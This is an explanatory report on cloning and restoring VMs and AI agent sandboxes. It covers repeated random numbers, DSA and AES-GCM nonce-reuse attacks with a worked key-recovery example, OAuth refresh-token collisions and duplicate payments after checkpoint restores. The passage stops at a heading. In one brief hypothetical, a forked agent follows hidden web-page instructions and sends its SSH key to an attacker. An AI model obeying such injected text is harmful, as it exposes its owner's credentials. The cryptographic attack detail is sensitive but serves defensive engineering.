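Programs need unpredictable numbers for keys, UUIDs (128-bit identifiers, usually chosen at random so that no two match) and nonces (values that a program must use only once with a given key). Most of these numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, whose internal state starts as a seed, a short string of unpredictable bits. For each request, a fixed formula turns the state into an output and a new state. Nobody can predict the outputs without knowing the state, but two generators with the same state produce the same outputs in the same order.

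The Linux kernel hashes together unpredictable events, such as the exact timing of hardware interrupts, and derives a 32-byte key from the result. The ChaCha20 cipher expands that key into as many random bytes as programs request (Donenfeld, 2022, *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18*). The kernel then overwrites the key with part of the output, so an intruder who reads the memory later can't reconstruct earlier numbers. Overwriting the key doesn't stop a clone from repeating numbers, because the clone has a copy of the current key and generates the same next numbers from it.

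How long two cloned kernels keep producing the same random numbers depends on what other inputs each one mixes into its generator. *Entropy for Clones*, an older guide to the microVM program Firecracker, says clones should diverge at once, because the kernel adds timer readings and, on newer Intel processors, output from a hardware generator. But the guide does not establish that this is enough for security, and it conservatively recommends clearing and refilling the kernel's generator after every restore. That caution was justified, because Linux sometimes produced exactly the same bits each time it resumed from one snapshot, as *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports.

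Applications can also have their own random number generators. The encryption library OpenSSL and Java's `SecureRandom` take a seed from the kernel and then produce numbers in their own memory, which is faster than calling the kernel every time. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker et al., 2021) explains why this is hard for a hosting company such as AWS. Even if the host refreshes the kernel's randomness after a restore and the customer uses a cryptographically secure generator, as both should, the combination is insecure because the customer's generator continues from the copied seed.

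Repeated random numbers also cause problems outside cryptography. Duplicate UUIDs can corrupt a database that uses them as keys, or make two requests look like one in a log. Programs also wait a random time before retrying a failed request so that they don't all return to an overloaded server at once, but clones that choose the same delays still do.

### The attacks of 2010

*When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) gave the first practical demonstration of the problem, against web browsers and a web server. The demonstration used full snapshots, including memory, made with the virtual-machine programs VMware and VirtualBox.

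The browser attack exploited how TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, usually set up connections at the time. The browser chose a secret number, encrypted it with the website's public key and sent it. Both sides then derived the session's encryption keys from that secret and two public values. Ristenpart and Yilek opened a browser, took a snapshot, restored it and visited one server, then restored it again and visited another. Firefox sent both servers the same secret in every trial, on Windows and on Ubuntu. Chrome did so on Ubuntu if it had visited an HTTPS site before the snapshot. The owner of a malicious site could therefore learn the secret and decrypt a recorded session between the same user and a bank. People had reason to use snapshots this way, because security experts recommended browsing in a virtual machine and then reverting it to remove any malware.

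After a restore, Firefox stopped repeating secrets once the user had generated about 100 mouse events, because it then added fresh randomness. Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari on Windows never sent the same secret to two different servers, but they sometimes sent the same secret to one server twice. The researchers saw no obvious way for an attacker to exploit this.

The server attack was worse, because it exposed a permanent key. Apache, the web server they tested, seeded its generator at startup. Before each HTTPS request it added only the time in seconds, the process number and part of the program's working memory. After a restore, the last two were often the same as before, so an attacker had only to connect at the same second on the server's clock. One of the researchers first timed this by hand, and they then wrote a script that tried to connect every tenth of a second.

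Each row below covers five restores, which make ten possible pairs. The last column is the number of pairs that would have given an attacker the server's private signing key.

| Virtual-machine program | Clock synchronised after restore | Host rebooted before every trial | Pairs with the same session ID | Pairs exposing the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | No | No | 6 | 6 |
| VMware | No | Yes | 3 | 1 |
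| VirtualBox | Yes | No | 10 | 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| VMware | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| VMware | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 |

Clock synchronisation often came too late to prevent the attack, because the restored machines turned on networking and answered requests before correcting their clocks. VirtualBox's resume time was also almost constant, which made it easy for the attacker to time the attack.

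TLS 1.3, the current version, has dropped the key-exchange method used in the browser attack and the signature scheme used in the server attack. The underlying mistakes are still possible because programs still generate random values long before using them, and common signature schemes still depend on a number that must never repeat.

### How two signatures reveal a private key

The server used DSA, a signature scheme with a private key *x* and public parameters *p*, *q* and *g*. To sign a message, the server hashes it to a number *h*, picks a secret random number *k*, and computes:

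```
r = (g^k mod p) mod q
s = (h + x·r) / k  mod q
```

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Working modulo *q* means keeping only the remainder after division by *q*, and dividing by *k* then means multiplying by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*.

Suppose *q* = 23, *x* = 7 and *k* = 5. A real *r* follows from *k* by the first formula, but for this small example *r* is simply set to 9. Two clones use the same *k* to sign messages with hashes 3 and 10:

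```
s1 = (3 + 7·9) / 5  = 66/5 = 20/5 = 4          (mod 23)
s2 = (10 + 7·9) / 5 = 73/5 = 4/5 = 4·14 = 10   (mod 23)
```

An attacker who sees both signatures notices that *r* is the same in each, which means *k* was too. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key and leaves *k* as the only unknown. Once the attacker has *k*, the first signature gives *x*:

```
k = (h1 − h2) / (s1 − s2) = (3 − 10) / (4 − 10) = 7/6 = 7·4 = 5    (mod 23)
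x = (s1·k − h1) / r       = (4·5 − 3) / 9 = 17/9 = 17·18 = 7       (mod 23)
```

A computer does the same arithmetic almost instantly with numbers of realistic size. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version used for many SSH and TLS keys, has the same equation for *s* and fails the same way if *k* repeats.

Deterministic signatures avoid this failure by computing *k* from the private key and the message, without a random number. Different messages then give different values of *k*, and two clones that sign the same message merely produce the same signature. Ed25519, a common type of SSH key, works this way.

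Ristenpart and Yilek proposed a related remedy called hedging. Before a program uses a random value, it uses a keyed hash to mix that value with the operation's other inputs, such as the key and the message. Signatures stay unforgeable even if the random value repeats or an attacker chooses it. In their version of OpenSSL, hedging slowed DSA signing by 3 to 8 per cent and had no discernible effect on the time needed to open a TLS connection. Hedging helps much less when a program generates a new long-term key, because there is usually nothing else to mix with the random value.

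### What a repeated encryption nonce reveals

AES-GCM, the most common way to encrypt network traffic, combines each message *P* with a keystream *S* by exclusive-or (written ⊕). The key and the nonce together determine *S*. Each encrypted message *C* also carries a tag *T*, which proves that nobody has altered it, computed with a secret value *H*. If two clones encrypt different messages with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper can calculate:

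```
C1 ⊕ C2 = (P1 ⊕ S) ⊕ (P2 ⊕ S) = P1 ⊕ P2
T1 ⊕ T2 = GHASH(H, C1) ⊕ GHASH(H, C2), an equation whose only unknown is H
```

The first line shows how the two messages differ, so anyone who knows or can guess one of them can read the other. The second line narrows *H* to a short list of candidates, and the eavesdropper can forge messages with the right one. Brooker and colleagues cite the US standard for AES-GCM, under which avoiding a repeat is almost as important as keeping the key secret.

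Clones can reuse a nonce even when their random number generators work properly. Many protocols number their messages and use the number as the nonce. Two clones that copied a live session hold the same key and counter, so they use the same next nonce. AES-GCM-SIV, an alternative encryption mode, tolerates repeated nonces and reveals only whether two messages were identical, but most deployed software doesn't use it.

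### Three ways to tell a program that it has been copied

A generator can avoid repeating numbers after a restore if it detects the restore before producing another number. Brooker and colleagues compared three ways to do this.

The first extends a protection that Linux already had for processes. When a Linux process forks, the child starts with a copy of the parent's memory, including any generator state. Since version 4.14, released in 2017, a program can mark areas of memory with a flag called `MADV_WIPEONFORK`, and the kernel fills them with zeros in the child. The proposed `MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND` does the same for snapshots:

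1. A library puts its generator state, or just a non-zero warning value, in a marked page of memory.
2. Before the host takes a snapshot, the guest kernel fills that page with zeros.
3. After a restore, the library checks the page before producing a number.
4. If it finds zeros, it fetches a new seed.

Wiping before the snapshot keeps the restore fast. A program could also mark a password for wiping. With OpenSSL's standard generator, the check had no measurable effect on speed.

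Microsoft introduced the VM Generation ID with the Hyper-V version in Windows Server 2012. The host puts a 128-bit random number at a known place in the virtual machine's memory, and changes it after a restore or clone but not after an ordinary reboot. Chalios (2022) describes the sequence on Linux in *#snapsafe*. The host writes a new number, notifies the guest and lets the guest's processors run. When the guest's kernel handles the notification, it compares the new number with the old one and, if they differ, mixes the new one into its random-number generator. Each clone receives a different number, so their generators produce different output from then on.

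Applications can't normally read the VM Generation ID, so the third mechanism, the System Generation ID (SysGenID), notifies them through a counter that the kernel raises whenever the VM Generation ID changes. A library opens the device `/dev/sysgenid` and either waits for a new value or checks a page of shared memory before each use. After reseeding, it writes the new value back as an acknowledgement. The host can wait for every library to acknowledge before it sends the restored machine any work. One slow library could delay the restore, so Brooker and colleagues recommended using SysGenID only for quick tasks. They also designed it to accept signals from sources other than a virtual machine's host. This matters for agents whose provider snapshots containers or single processes, because restoring a process with a tool such as CRIU doesn't change the VM Generation ID.

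### What reached Linux

The 2021 paper describes both of its interfaces as contributions to Linux, but neither became part of the mainline kernel. Donenfeld (2022), who maintains the kernel's random-number code, wrote in February 2022 that Amazon's work seemed to have stalled, and objected to the complexity of the device it offered to applications. He proposed that the kernel reseed itself and do nothing else. Amazon's encryption library, AWS-LC, still contains code that looks for the SysGenID device, `/dev/sysgenid`.

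Donenfeld's simpler version arrived in Linux 5.18 in 2022. When the VM Generation ID changes, the kernel hashes the new value into its pool of randomness and immediately replaces its key. A small gap remains, because the guest may start running and produce numbers before it handles the notification. Donenfeld described the improvement as going "from 5 minutes of problems to some microseconds". The same release made WireGuard, which runs inside the kernel, discard its session keys after a restore. This deals with the copied message counter, which reseeding alone would not fix.

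Generators inside applications were still unprotected. Chalios, in *#snapsafety*, a 2024 conference talk, warned that two of them could return identical streams after a clone. Amazon's engineers had proposed that the kernel notify applications whenever the VM Generation ID changed. Donenfeld had rejected the patch, but it got into the kernel anyway, apparently by mistake. He explains why he removed it in *Revert "vmgenid: emit uevent when VMGENID updates"*. Chalios's colleague at Amazon, Graf (2024), in *Re: [REGRESSION] Re: [PATCH] Revert "vmgenid: emit uevent when VMGENID updates"*, argued that applications with unique data need to know about clones for reasons unrelated to randomness.

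Linux has since added two interfaces that help applications avoid repeating random numbers after a restore. The first, added in version 6.11 in 2024, is a faster form of `getrandom()`, the call programs use to ask Linux for random bytes. The kernel supplies code that generates the numbers inside the program. According to the Linux kernel's *random: introduce generic vDSO getrandom() implementation*, that code compares its own record with a counter of the kernel's reseeds, both before and after it generates numbers. If the kernel has reseeded in the meantime, the code discards the result, fetches a new key and starts again. A restored virtual machine reseeds its kernel, so these in-program generators also get a new key, after the same brief gap. The GNU C Library, which most Linux distributions rely on, adopted the fast version in November 2024, according to *GNU C Library Merges Support for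 getrandom vDSO* (Larabel, 2024).

This protects a program that gets all its random numbers from `getrandom()`, but not one that called `getrandom()` only once, before the snapshot, to seed its own generator.

musl, a smaller C library common in container images, has not adopted the fast version. A contributor argued for it in August 2026 because of the danger from clones. musl's maintainer replied that nobody had ever promised to support cloning, and called copying a machine with sensitive cryptographic state "an inherently unsafe thing to be doing in production" (Felker (2026), in *Re: vDSO-based getrandom*). He also worried that some future kernel might substitute a faster but weaker source, though he did not rule out adopting the fast version. Programs built with musl are no less safe in the meantime if they call the kernel for every number, because the kernel reseeds after a clone. But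 Felker also mentioned an alternative in which the library would call the kernel only for a first seed. That design would repeat numbers after a clone, and companies that host agents now sell cloning of live systems as a standard feature.

Amazon contributed the second new interface in 2026, a counter in VMClock, which is a virtual device that gives guests the time. According to *Merge branch 'ptp-vmclock-add-vm-generation-counter-and-acpi-notification'* (Itazuri, 2026), the host raises the counter when it loads a snapshot but not when it moves a running machine to other hardware. An application can check the counter in shared memory or wait for a notification, then replace UUIDs, reset connections and reseed its random number generator. This is close to what SysGenID offered, except that programs don't acknowledge the change.

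| Interface | What it protects | In mainline Linux |
|---|---|---|
| `MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND` | Any memory a program marks | No |
| SysGenID | Programs that watch the counter | No |
| VM Generation ID | The kernel's generator, and WireGuard's session keys | Since 5.18 (2022) |
| Fast `getrandom()` | Programs that use it for every number | Since 6.11 (2024) |
| VMClock generation counter | Programs that watch the counter | Merged in 2026 |

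The last three also need support from the host. Even with a new kernel, a guest gets no signal that it was cloned unless the virtual-machine program running it changes the identifier or raises the counter.

### The gap between generating a value and using it

Reseeding affects only numbers that a program has yet to generate. Suppose the example agent is about to make a payment and generates a UUID as an idempotency token, which the payment service uses to recognise a repeated request and charge only once. If the developer forks the sandbox before the agent sends the request, both forks will send the same UUID, even though every generator worked correctly. If the forks are buying different things, the service may treat the second payment as a repeat of the first and ignore it.

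Brooker and colleagues acknowledge that none of their mechanisms rules this out. A program is safe only if it generates a value, uses it and discards it in one step that a snapshot can't interrupt, and few programs work like that. Something outside the program has to prevent the restored machine from making connections or changing stored data until its software has responded to the restore. AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs on demand, can do this because it controls when each request enters a virtual machine. Even on Lambda, this is enough only if the program doesn't keep a random value from one request to the next. Chalios wanted to cut the network before the snapshot and reconnect it once applications had adjusted.

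AWS's 2026 instructions for Lambda MicroVMs leave much of this work to the customer. When a customer builds an image, AWS starts the application, waits for it to finish preparing and takes a Firecracker snapshot of its memory, disk and open connections. Every microVM launched from that version of the image resumes from the same point. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells customers to generate unique IDs, secrets and random values after a microVM starts, never during the build. If a library has already generated one, the customer should replace it in the `/run` hook, which is customer code that AWS calls when a microVM starts from the image.

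For random numbers, AWS recommends libraries that read from the kernel's devices, `/dev/random` or `/dev/urandom`. By default these include `SecureRandom` in Java 11 and later, `crypto.randomBytes` in Node.js, and `SystemRandom` in Python 3.12 and later. For OpenSSL, AWS recommends either building on its own base image, which contains a patched version, or installing the patched package, `openssl-snapsafe-libs`. AWS evidently still considers ordinary OpenSSL unsafe to clone, five years after its engineers described the problem.

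Some copied values need attention even though no generator will use them again. Firecracker's guide notes that all clones share a `boot_id`, a random string that Linux creates at startup. Programs can't change it, but an administrator can hide it by placing another file over it. Like systemd's guide for image builders, Firecracker's guide also recommends deleting the saved random seed before the copy is made.

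### What fresh randomness leaves unchanged

Suppose both forks of the example agent run a current kernel and a patched OpenSSL, on a host that changes the VM Generation ID. If each fork now creates an SSH key, the two keys will differ. But both forks still have the original agent's SSH key, and the test server accepts it from all three machines. The repository token, refresh token, browser cookie, payment key and unused approval token also remain valid. A generation identifier can alert the software in a fork that it is running in a copy, but only the service that accepts a credential can invalidate it.

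## What goes wrong when two running agents hold the same credential, and can a service notice?

Suppose the developer in the example keeps both the original agent (copy A) and its fork (copy B) running. Each has its own disk and memory, but both hold the same six credentials. At first, every service accepts both copies. Problems arise when the developer needs to treat the copies differently, or when a service is designed to work with only one of them.

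### Four ways in which sharing fails

Shared credentials make it hard to find out which copy did something. If a forced push wipes a colleague's commits from the repository, the Git host's log shows the time and the token, but both copies use that token. The agent's own logs may not identify the copy either, because the fork also copied the session identifier that programs in both sandboxes write on every line. The developer has to match the Git host's log against the sandbox provider's records of each machine, if the provider keeps any. Even separate tokens may not help if the issuer doesn't label them distinctly. SynapseAI's *OAuth token management* reproduces a user's complaint that claude.ai listed every long-lived Claude Code token as "Claude Code", with a rough age.

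Revoking the credential stops both copies. If B gets into a loop and keeps sending payments, the developer can revoke the payment key, but A then loses access too, perhaps halfway through a legitimate payment. Terminating B's sandbox would leave A running, but this works only if the key has not left the sandbox. Logging out can also revoke a shared credential. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, Claude Code's logout command revokes the credential created by one type of sign-in to the company's developer console. If A and B both hold that credential, logging out in B should log A out as well.

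If one copy leaks a shared credential, an attacker can use it to access everything the other copies use it for. Suppose B opens a web page with hidden instructions, follows them and sends its SSH key to an attacker. The attacker can now log in to the test server as A does, although A never opened the page. The chance of a leak also grows with the number of copies. If each of 100 forks had a 1% chance of leaking the key, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure would probably be lower, because forks of one agent tend to read the same pages and so their leaks would not be independent.

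*Scope credentials to the container; re-paste PATs on every rebuild* (2026) is a design decision meant to limit this damage in a project that runs Claude in containers. A personal access token for a Git host often covers several repositories, so a compromised session could reach all of them. The project therefore keeps each token in one container and makes the developer paste it in again after every rebuild. The containers still share one Claude login.

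Finally, copies can exceed a shared rate limit or end each other's sessions. If the payment service allows 100 requests a minute per key and the agent limits itself to 80, two copies can send 160, and the service will refuse some requests from both. The copies also share a browser cookie, so when A logs out of the web dashboard, B's session ends too, and B is sent to the login page in the middle of a task.

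### How one refresh can disable both copies

The refresh token causes the most serious collision, because ordinary use by both copies can lock both of them out. Many issuers rotate refresh tokens, meaning they replace the token every time a program uses it. RFC 9700, the Internet Engineering Task Force's January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, requires issuers that give refresh tokens to public clients to either bind each token to a key or rotate it. Public clients are programs, such as command-line tools, that have no secret of their own to identify them to the issuer.

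With rotation, the issuer invalidates the old token but keeps a record linking it to the new one. If anyone presents the old token again, the issuer assumes that two parties hold it and revokes the current token. The table shows how this affects A and B, which both start with refresh token R1 and an access token that lasts an hour.

| Time | Copy A | Copy B | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Holds R1 and an access token valid until 11:00 | Holds the same two tokens | Accepts R1 |
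| 10:55 | Sends R1; receives R2 and an access token valid until 11:55 | Works with the old access token | Invalidates R1 and accepts R2 |
| 10:57 | Works | Sends R1 and gets an error | Detects the reuse and revokes R2 |
| 11:00 | Works | Stops when its access token expires | |
| 11:50 | Sends R2 and gets an error | | Refuses R2 |
| 11:55 | Stops when its access token expires | | |

RFC 9700 requires only that the issuer revoke the refresh token. If the issuer also cancels access tokens, A stops at 10:57. Otherwise A fails almost an hour after the cause, although it always used the newest token it had. A person then has to log in again.

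The issuer cannot exempt A from revocation, because it cannot verify that A is legitimate. A thief who copied R1 and used it before the real agent did would have produced the same requests in the same order. RFC 9700 acknowledges this and accepts that stopping a possible attack requires a new login.

Rotation also misses many clones. If B finishes its work by 10:55 and never refreshes, the issuer gets no sign that B existed. The issuer also gets no sign of B if A stops before its first refresh and B carries on, because the tokens then form one unbroken chain.

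### Coding agents that lost their logins

Users of coding agents have run into this problem without forking a machine. *Why my Claude switcher broke overnight*, a blog post from April 2026, describes the case closest to cloning. The blogger had written a tool that switched between two Claude accounts by saving a copy of each account's tokens to disk. The next morning, both saved logins failed with the error `invalid_grant`. Other Claude processes, such as an editor extension or a forgotten terminal, had refreshed the live login in the background, so the refresh token in the saved copy no longer worked.

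The author changed the tool to try one refresh when Claude's servers reject an access token. The author estimates that this works nine times out of ten, because usually only the access token has expired. If another process has already used the refresh token, the user still has to log in again.

Codex had a similar fault when several processes shared one login file. OpenAI's developers first noticed that the program kept retrying with permanently invalid refresh tokens. *Improved token refresh handling to address "Re-connecting" behavior* made it stop and show the user whether the token had expired, already been used or been revoked, partly so the developers could learn why used tokens were turning up. According to a later change, *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, users continued to report the problem.

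In March 2026, Chen reproduced the fault in a test for a third change, *Fix: proactive auth refresh to reload guarded disk state first*. Chen started two processes with the same login file and connected them to a mock token server. Process B loaded the token and slept while process A refreshed it and saved the replacement. When B woke up, it sent the old token from memory. Chen changed Codex to reread the file before refreshing. In the repeated test, B found A's new token on disk, and the server received one request instead of two.

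That fix works only if the processes share a disk. Codex compares the token in memory with the token in the file, and if they match, it requests a new one from the issuer. In a forked sandbox they match because B has its own copy of the file, which A's refresh didn't update. B therefore sends the token A already used, as it would have before the fix.

OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* accordingly tells users to keep one login file per machine, or per series of jobs that never overlap. It says a login may stop working if another machine or a concurrent job refreshes it. Codex normally refreshes a login when the last refresh is more than about eight days old, so two forks that run for an hour will rarely both try to refresh it. But a fork also copies the date of the last refresh, so if the login was already due for one, both copies will try to refresh it as soon as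 they need it.

The same race can affect the outside tools an agent uses. Mercer's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized?* summarises a bug report about tool servers that Claude Code reaches through MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools. Several Claude Code processes started within seconds of each other. One refreshed its login, another got `invalid_grant`, and afterwards every session had to log in again. This is a secondhand account from a company that sells a credential vault, but it matches the pattern RFC 9700 describes.

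Logging in separately for each copy doesn't always help. According to the documentation for OpenClaw (2026), an agent program that can use both Claude and Codex accounts, some issuers cancel a user's older refresh tokens when the user logs in to the same application again. Someone who logs in through both OpenClaw and another tool may later find that one of them has been logged out. When OpenClaw runs Codex, it passes along only a short-lived access token, so the long-lived secret never leaves OpenClaw.

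Credentials that don't rotate avoid these lockouts. OpenAI recommends an API key for most automated jobs. Anthropic offers a command that creates an OAuth token valid for one year, which a developer can set on any machine. Any number of forks can use such a credential at once, but the issuer no longer gets the warning that a reused refresh token would have given.

### Grace periods

An issuer can tolerate legitimate copies by accepting an old refresh token for a short time. SAM's *The Rotating Token Race* describes how its platform for running coding agents did this. SAM's server refreshes tokens for its users' Codex sessions. When two sessions shared a login, one refreshed first and the other then presented the old token. The server treated that token as possibly stolen and returned an access token without a refresh token, which made Codex crash.

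SAM's server now stores a hash of each replaced token for five minutes. A session that presents the old token within that time gets the current tokens and continues working. SAM's post argues that this adds little risk, because a thief with a replaced token gains only five more minutes of access. But in the post's code, the current tokens include the refresh token, so a thief who presents the replaced token in time can keep refreshing after the five minutes end.

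Grace periods also help clients that nobody has copied. *520 during refresh_token rotation permanently orphans the offline access token*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, raises the possibility that the server uses up a refresh token but its reply never reaches the app. The app then has no valid token, and the merchant may have to reinstall it. A strict issuer would treat a retry with the old token as a sign of theft. Another thread, *Is the 1-hour refresh-token retry window a stable contract*, asks whether Shopify will keep the hour it allows for such retries, given the stricter rule in RFC 9700. That hour gives honest apps ample time to recover, but it also gives anyone who has stolen the old token the same time to use it.

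### Why identical copies look the same

A service identifies a caller by asking for something only that caller should be able to produce, such as a password or a signature. At the moment of the fork, A and B hold the same data, so B can produce anything that A can, and a correct response shows only that the caller is one of the agents holding the credential. Asking the agent whether it is the original doesn't help, because both copies have the original's history. Their sandbox IDs differ, but a service can rely on an ID only if a party other than the agent itself confirms it.

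Special hardware doesn't automatically solve this problem. Intel's SGX lets a processor run a program in an enclave, an area of encrypted memory protected from the rest of the machine. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) distinguishes two ways of copying an enclave. Live cloning copies a running enclave with its memory. SGX prevents this because a protected memory page assigned to one enclave can't be reassigned to another. Non-live cloning starts the same program a second time with the same stored data. SGX allows this on a single machine, and both enclaves have the same identity values because those depend on the program and its signer. According to *No Forking Way* (2023), a paper on detecting such clones, Intel acknowledges that it has no mechanism to tell them apart.

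Copies become distinguishable once they start to act. A receives R2 while B still has R1, their counters advance at different rates, and their requests may come from different addresses. A service that remembers earlier requests can then notice a request that doesn't fit a single agent's history. A second copy probably exists in that case, but the service can't tell from the mismatch which copy the owner wants to keep.

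### Signature counters

The clearest attempt to detect copied keys is in WebAuthn, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for passkeys and security keys, published as *Web Authentication*. A device called an authenticator holds a private key and signs a challenge from the website, and it may include a counter with each signature. Once a website has seen a value above zero, the counter must rise with every later sign-in, as ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) explains.

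Suppose the agent's browser had a software authenticator whose counter stood at 40 when the developer forked the sandbox. A signs in with 41, and the website stores that number. B then also signs in with 41. The number hasn't risen, so the website has evidence of two copies. Under the WebAuthn rule quoted by Shibboleth, a login software project, websites should include this signal in their risk assessment.

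A counter check can easily flag the wrong copy. If B had signed in five times before A's first attempt, the website would have stored 45 from B, and A's 41 would look suspicious. A thief who knows or guesses the current value can also choose a higher one. ImperialViolet points out that if the website only rejects the sign-in, the thief can raise the counter and try again, so the website would have to lock the account and investigate.

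Two legitimate sign-ins can trigger the same alarm if they arrive out of order. In *Should race condition be added as a reason for a signature counter not increasing?*, a public discussion of the standard, one participant doubted that a website could tell this apart from cloning. Another, zacknewman, suggested comparing the counter with the value stored when the sign-in began instead of the latest stored value. The website would then accept both legitimate sign-ins, but it could also accept a clone that signed in during the same interval, and a longer time limit would increase that risk.

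Few websites seem to use the counter. ImperialViolet had never heard of the counter catching an attack, and had seen only websites that treated a mismatch as a temporary error. Miller, who maintains a WebAuthn library, wrote in January 2026 that he found it hard to believe anyone meaningfully enforced the check. The check is also becoming less useful because passkeys synced between devices have no counter. Syncing deliberately puts the same key on several devices, which would all have to agree on the counter's value.

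### Comparing the signals

A service can also look at where requests come from. This is unreliable for agents in the cloud, because two sandboxes from one provider may share an outgoing network address. If a provider pauses an agent and resumes it in another data centre, its address may also change even though nobody has copied it.

The server could instead keep the counter itself, by sending a fresh unpredictable value with each reply and requiring the agent to return it with its next request. After a fork, A and B hold the same value, so whichever copy calls second sends one that has already been used. This applies refresh-token rotation to every request, so it would reveal an active clone within one request instead of at the next refresh. It would also cause more false alarms, since agents often send several requests at once and replies sometimes get lost.

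| Signal | Clones it misses | When it blames a legitimate copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reused refresh token | A copy that stops before refreshing, or that carries on alone | Another copy refreshed first, or the reply to its own refresh got lost |
| Signature counter that fails to rise | A copy that always sends a higher number, and any key without a counter | The other copy has signed in more often, or two sign-ins arrived out of order |
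| Unexpected network location | Copies behind the same address | The provider moved the agent |
| Reused value from the server's last reply | A copy that makes no request, or that carries on alone | The other copy called first, a reply got lost, or the agent sent requests in parallel |

A service can trust an alarm more when more than one signal supports it. If a refresh token is reused from a new address, for example, a lost reply is less likely to be the cause. But two planned forks with different providers would produce the same signals, and the service still wouldn't know whether the owner had approved them.

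### Tokens bound to a key

RFC 9700 gives key-bound tokens as the alternative to rotation and names two methods for binding them. In one of them, mutual TLS, the program presents its own certificate when it opens an encrypted connection and proves that it has the matching private key. The issuer ties the token to that certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses the same certificate.

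With DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the program signs a statement for each request that gives the request's method and address, the time and a random ID. The service checks the signature against the public key that the issuer tied to the token. An attacker who copies the token and an old statement from a log can't change the statement to fit a different request, and a service that remembers recent IDs can reject a reused statement.

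Neither DPoP nor mutual TLS stops a clone that also has the private key. Suppose the issuer binds the example agent's repository token to a key stored in a file, and B has both the token and the file. With DPoP, B can sign a new statement with its own random ID and the current time. With mutual TLS, B can open a new connection with the same certificate, even if A's old connections were closed during the fork.

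Key binding can even make clones harder to detect, because RFC 9700 lets an issuer choose it instead of rotation. Without rotation, the issuer can't detect a clone by noticing that a used token has been presented again. Using both would protect against a stolen token and still reveal two copies that both refresh, but it would also cause the lockouts described above.

### Keys in hardware and virtual TPMs

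A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that signs data without revealing the private key. If the agent's key is in a TPM, a snapshot contains only the token and a reference to the key. A fork on another computer can't produce the required signatures, so it needs its own key and a new token.

A fork on the same computer may still be able to use the chip. If the host lets both sandboxes send requests to the chip, it signs for B just as it does for A. Stored enclave data has the same weakness. SGX encrypts the data with a key that depends on the machine and the enclave's identity. An enclave on another machine can't read it, but a clone on the same machine can, because it shares both the machine and the identity.

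When the key is kept in a hardware chip, a host that controls access to the chip can refuse B's requests while still accepting A's, without replacing the key. It can also record which sandbox requested each signature. To do either, the host must identify each sandbox by something outside it, such as the connection it uses, because a name stored inside A would also be in B.

Virtual machines often use a virtual TPM, which is software on the host that imitates the chip and keeps its keys in stored data. If the host copies that data when it clones a machine, both machines have the same TPM keys and either can use a token bound to them, even if a program that reads the guest's files can't get the keys. If the host gives the clone an empty virtual TPM instead, the clone can't use the old tokens, and it may be unable to open a disk whose encryption key the old TPM protected.

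## Can restoring a checkpoint revive a spent or revoked credential?

A copied credential can cause problems even if two copies of the agent never run at the same time. Suppose the example agent receives its one-use approval token at 10:00, and the host takes a snapshot that includes memory. At 10:05 the agent uses the token to approve a release. At 10:10 the sandbox crashes, and the host restores the agent from the snapshot. The restored agent holds the token and has no memory of using it. The release is still live because restoring the sandbox doesn't change anything at the deployment service.

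The deployment service refuses the token the second time if it keeps a list of spent tokens. If it checks only the token's signature, it accepts the token, because the signature is still valid. If the developer revoked the repository token at 10:07, the restore puts it back in the sandbox, but the Git host still refuses it. Restoring a refresh token can also trigger the reuse detection described earlier.

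### Payments made twice

A restored agent may repeat an action because it has lost the record of doing it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from March, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a UUID as the payment's reference, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and Bob crashes the agent with a malformed reply. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new UUID, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Each further crash can earn him another $500. An auditor would have trouble spotting the fraud, because every payment has its own reference and looks legitimate.

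The bank can recognise a repeated payment only if the agent retries with the same ID, but here the checkpoint came before the agent generated the ID. The earlier example of two forks making different payments had the opposite problem. The snapshot came after the agent generated the UUID, so both forks had the same one.

An ordinary program restored to a point before it generated its UUID would also generate a new one. Workflow engines prevent this for ordinary programs by recording each random value and supplying it again when the program reaches the same step. Some also require the program's logic to be deterministic, so it always reaches the same steps in the same order.

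Zheng and colleagues argue that these methods fail for agents because a language model doesn't reliably produce the same output twice. Even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the model always choose the most likely next word, rounding differences in the GPU's arithmetic can change the text. After a restore, the model might write "payment for invoice 118" where it had written "invoice 118", or check the account balance before paying. The service then receives a request that doesn't match any earlier one, and the workflow engine may have no matching step for the value it recorded.

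The researchers tested this with Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead of on Claude. They used Claude Code's own checkpoints and simulated a bank that detected repeated UUIDs, a cloud provider that created servers, and an approval service. Each checkpoint came after the agent verified the request and before it took the irreversible action. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate action, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did.

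This contrast is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but 10 trials with one model are a small sample, and 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%. The researchers also put every checkpoint just before the irreversible action, where a repeat was most likely, so the result doesn't show how often restored agents repeat actions in ordinary use.

They also collected reports of repeated or inconsistent tool actions from 12 agent frameworks, and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. CrewAI users reported that emails went out twice. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session can't undo its effects on outside services. Some of the reported problems have causes other than restores, such as an outside service delivering the same notification twice, so the survey shows that duplicates are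 common but not how many come from restores.

### A spent approval used again

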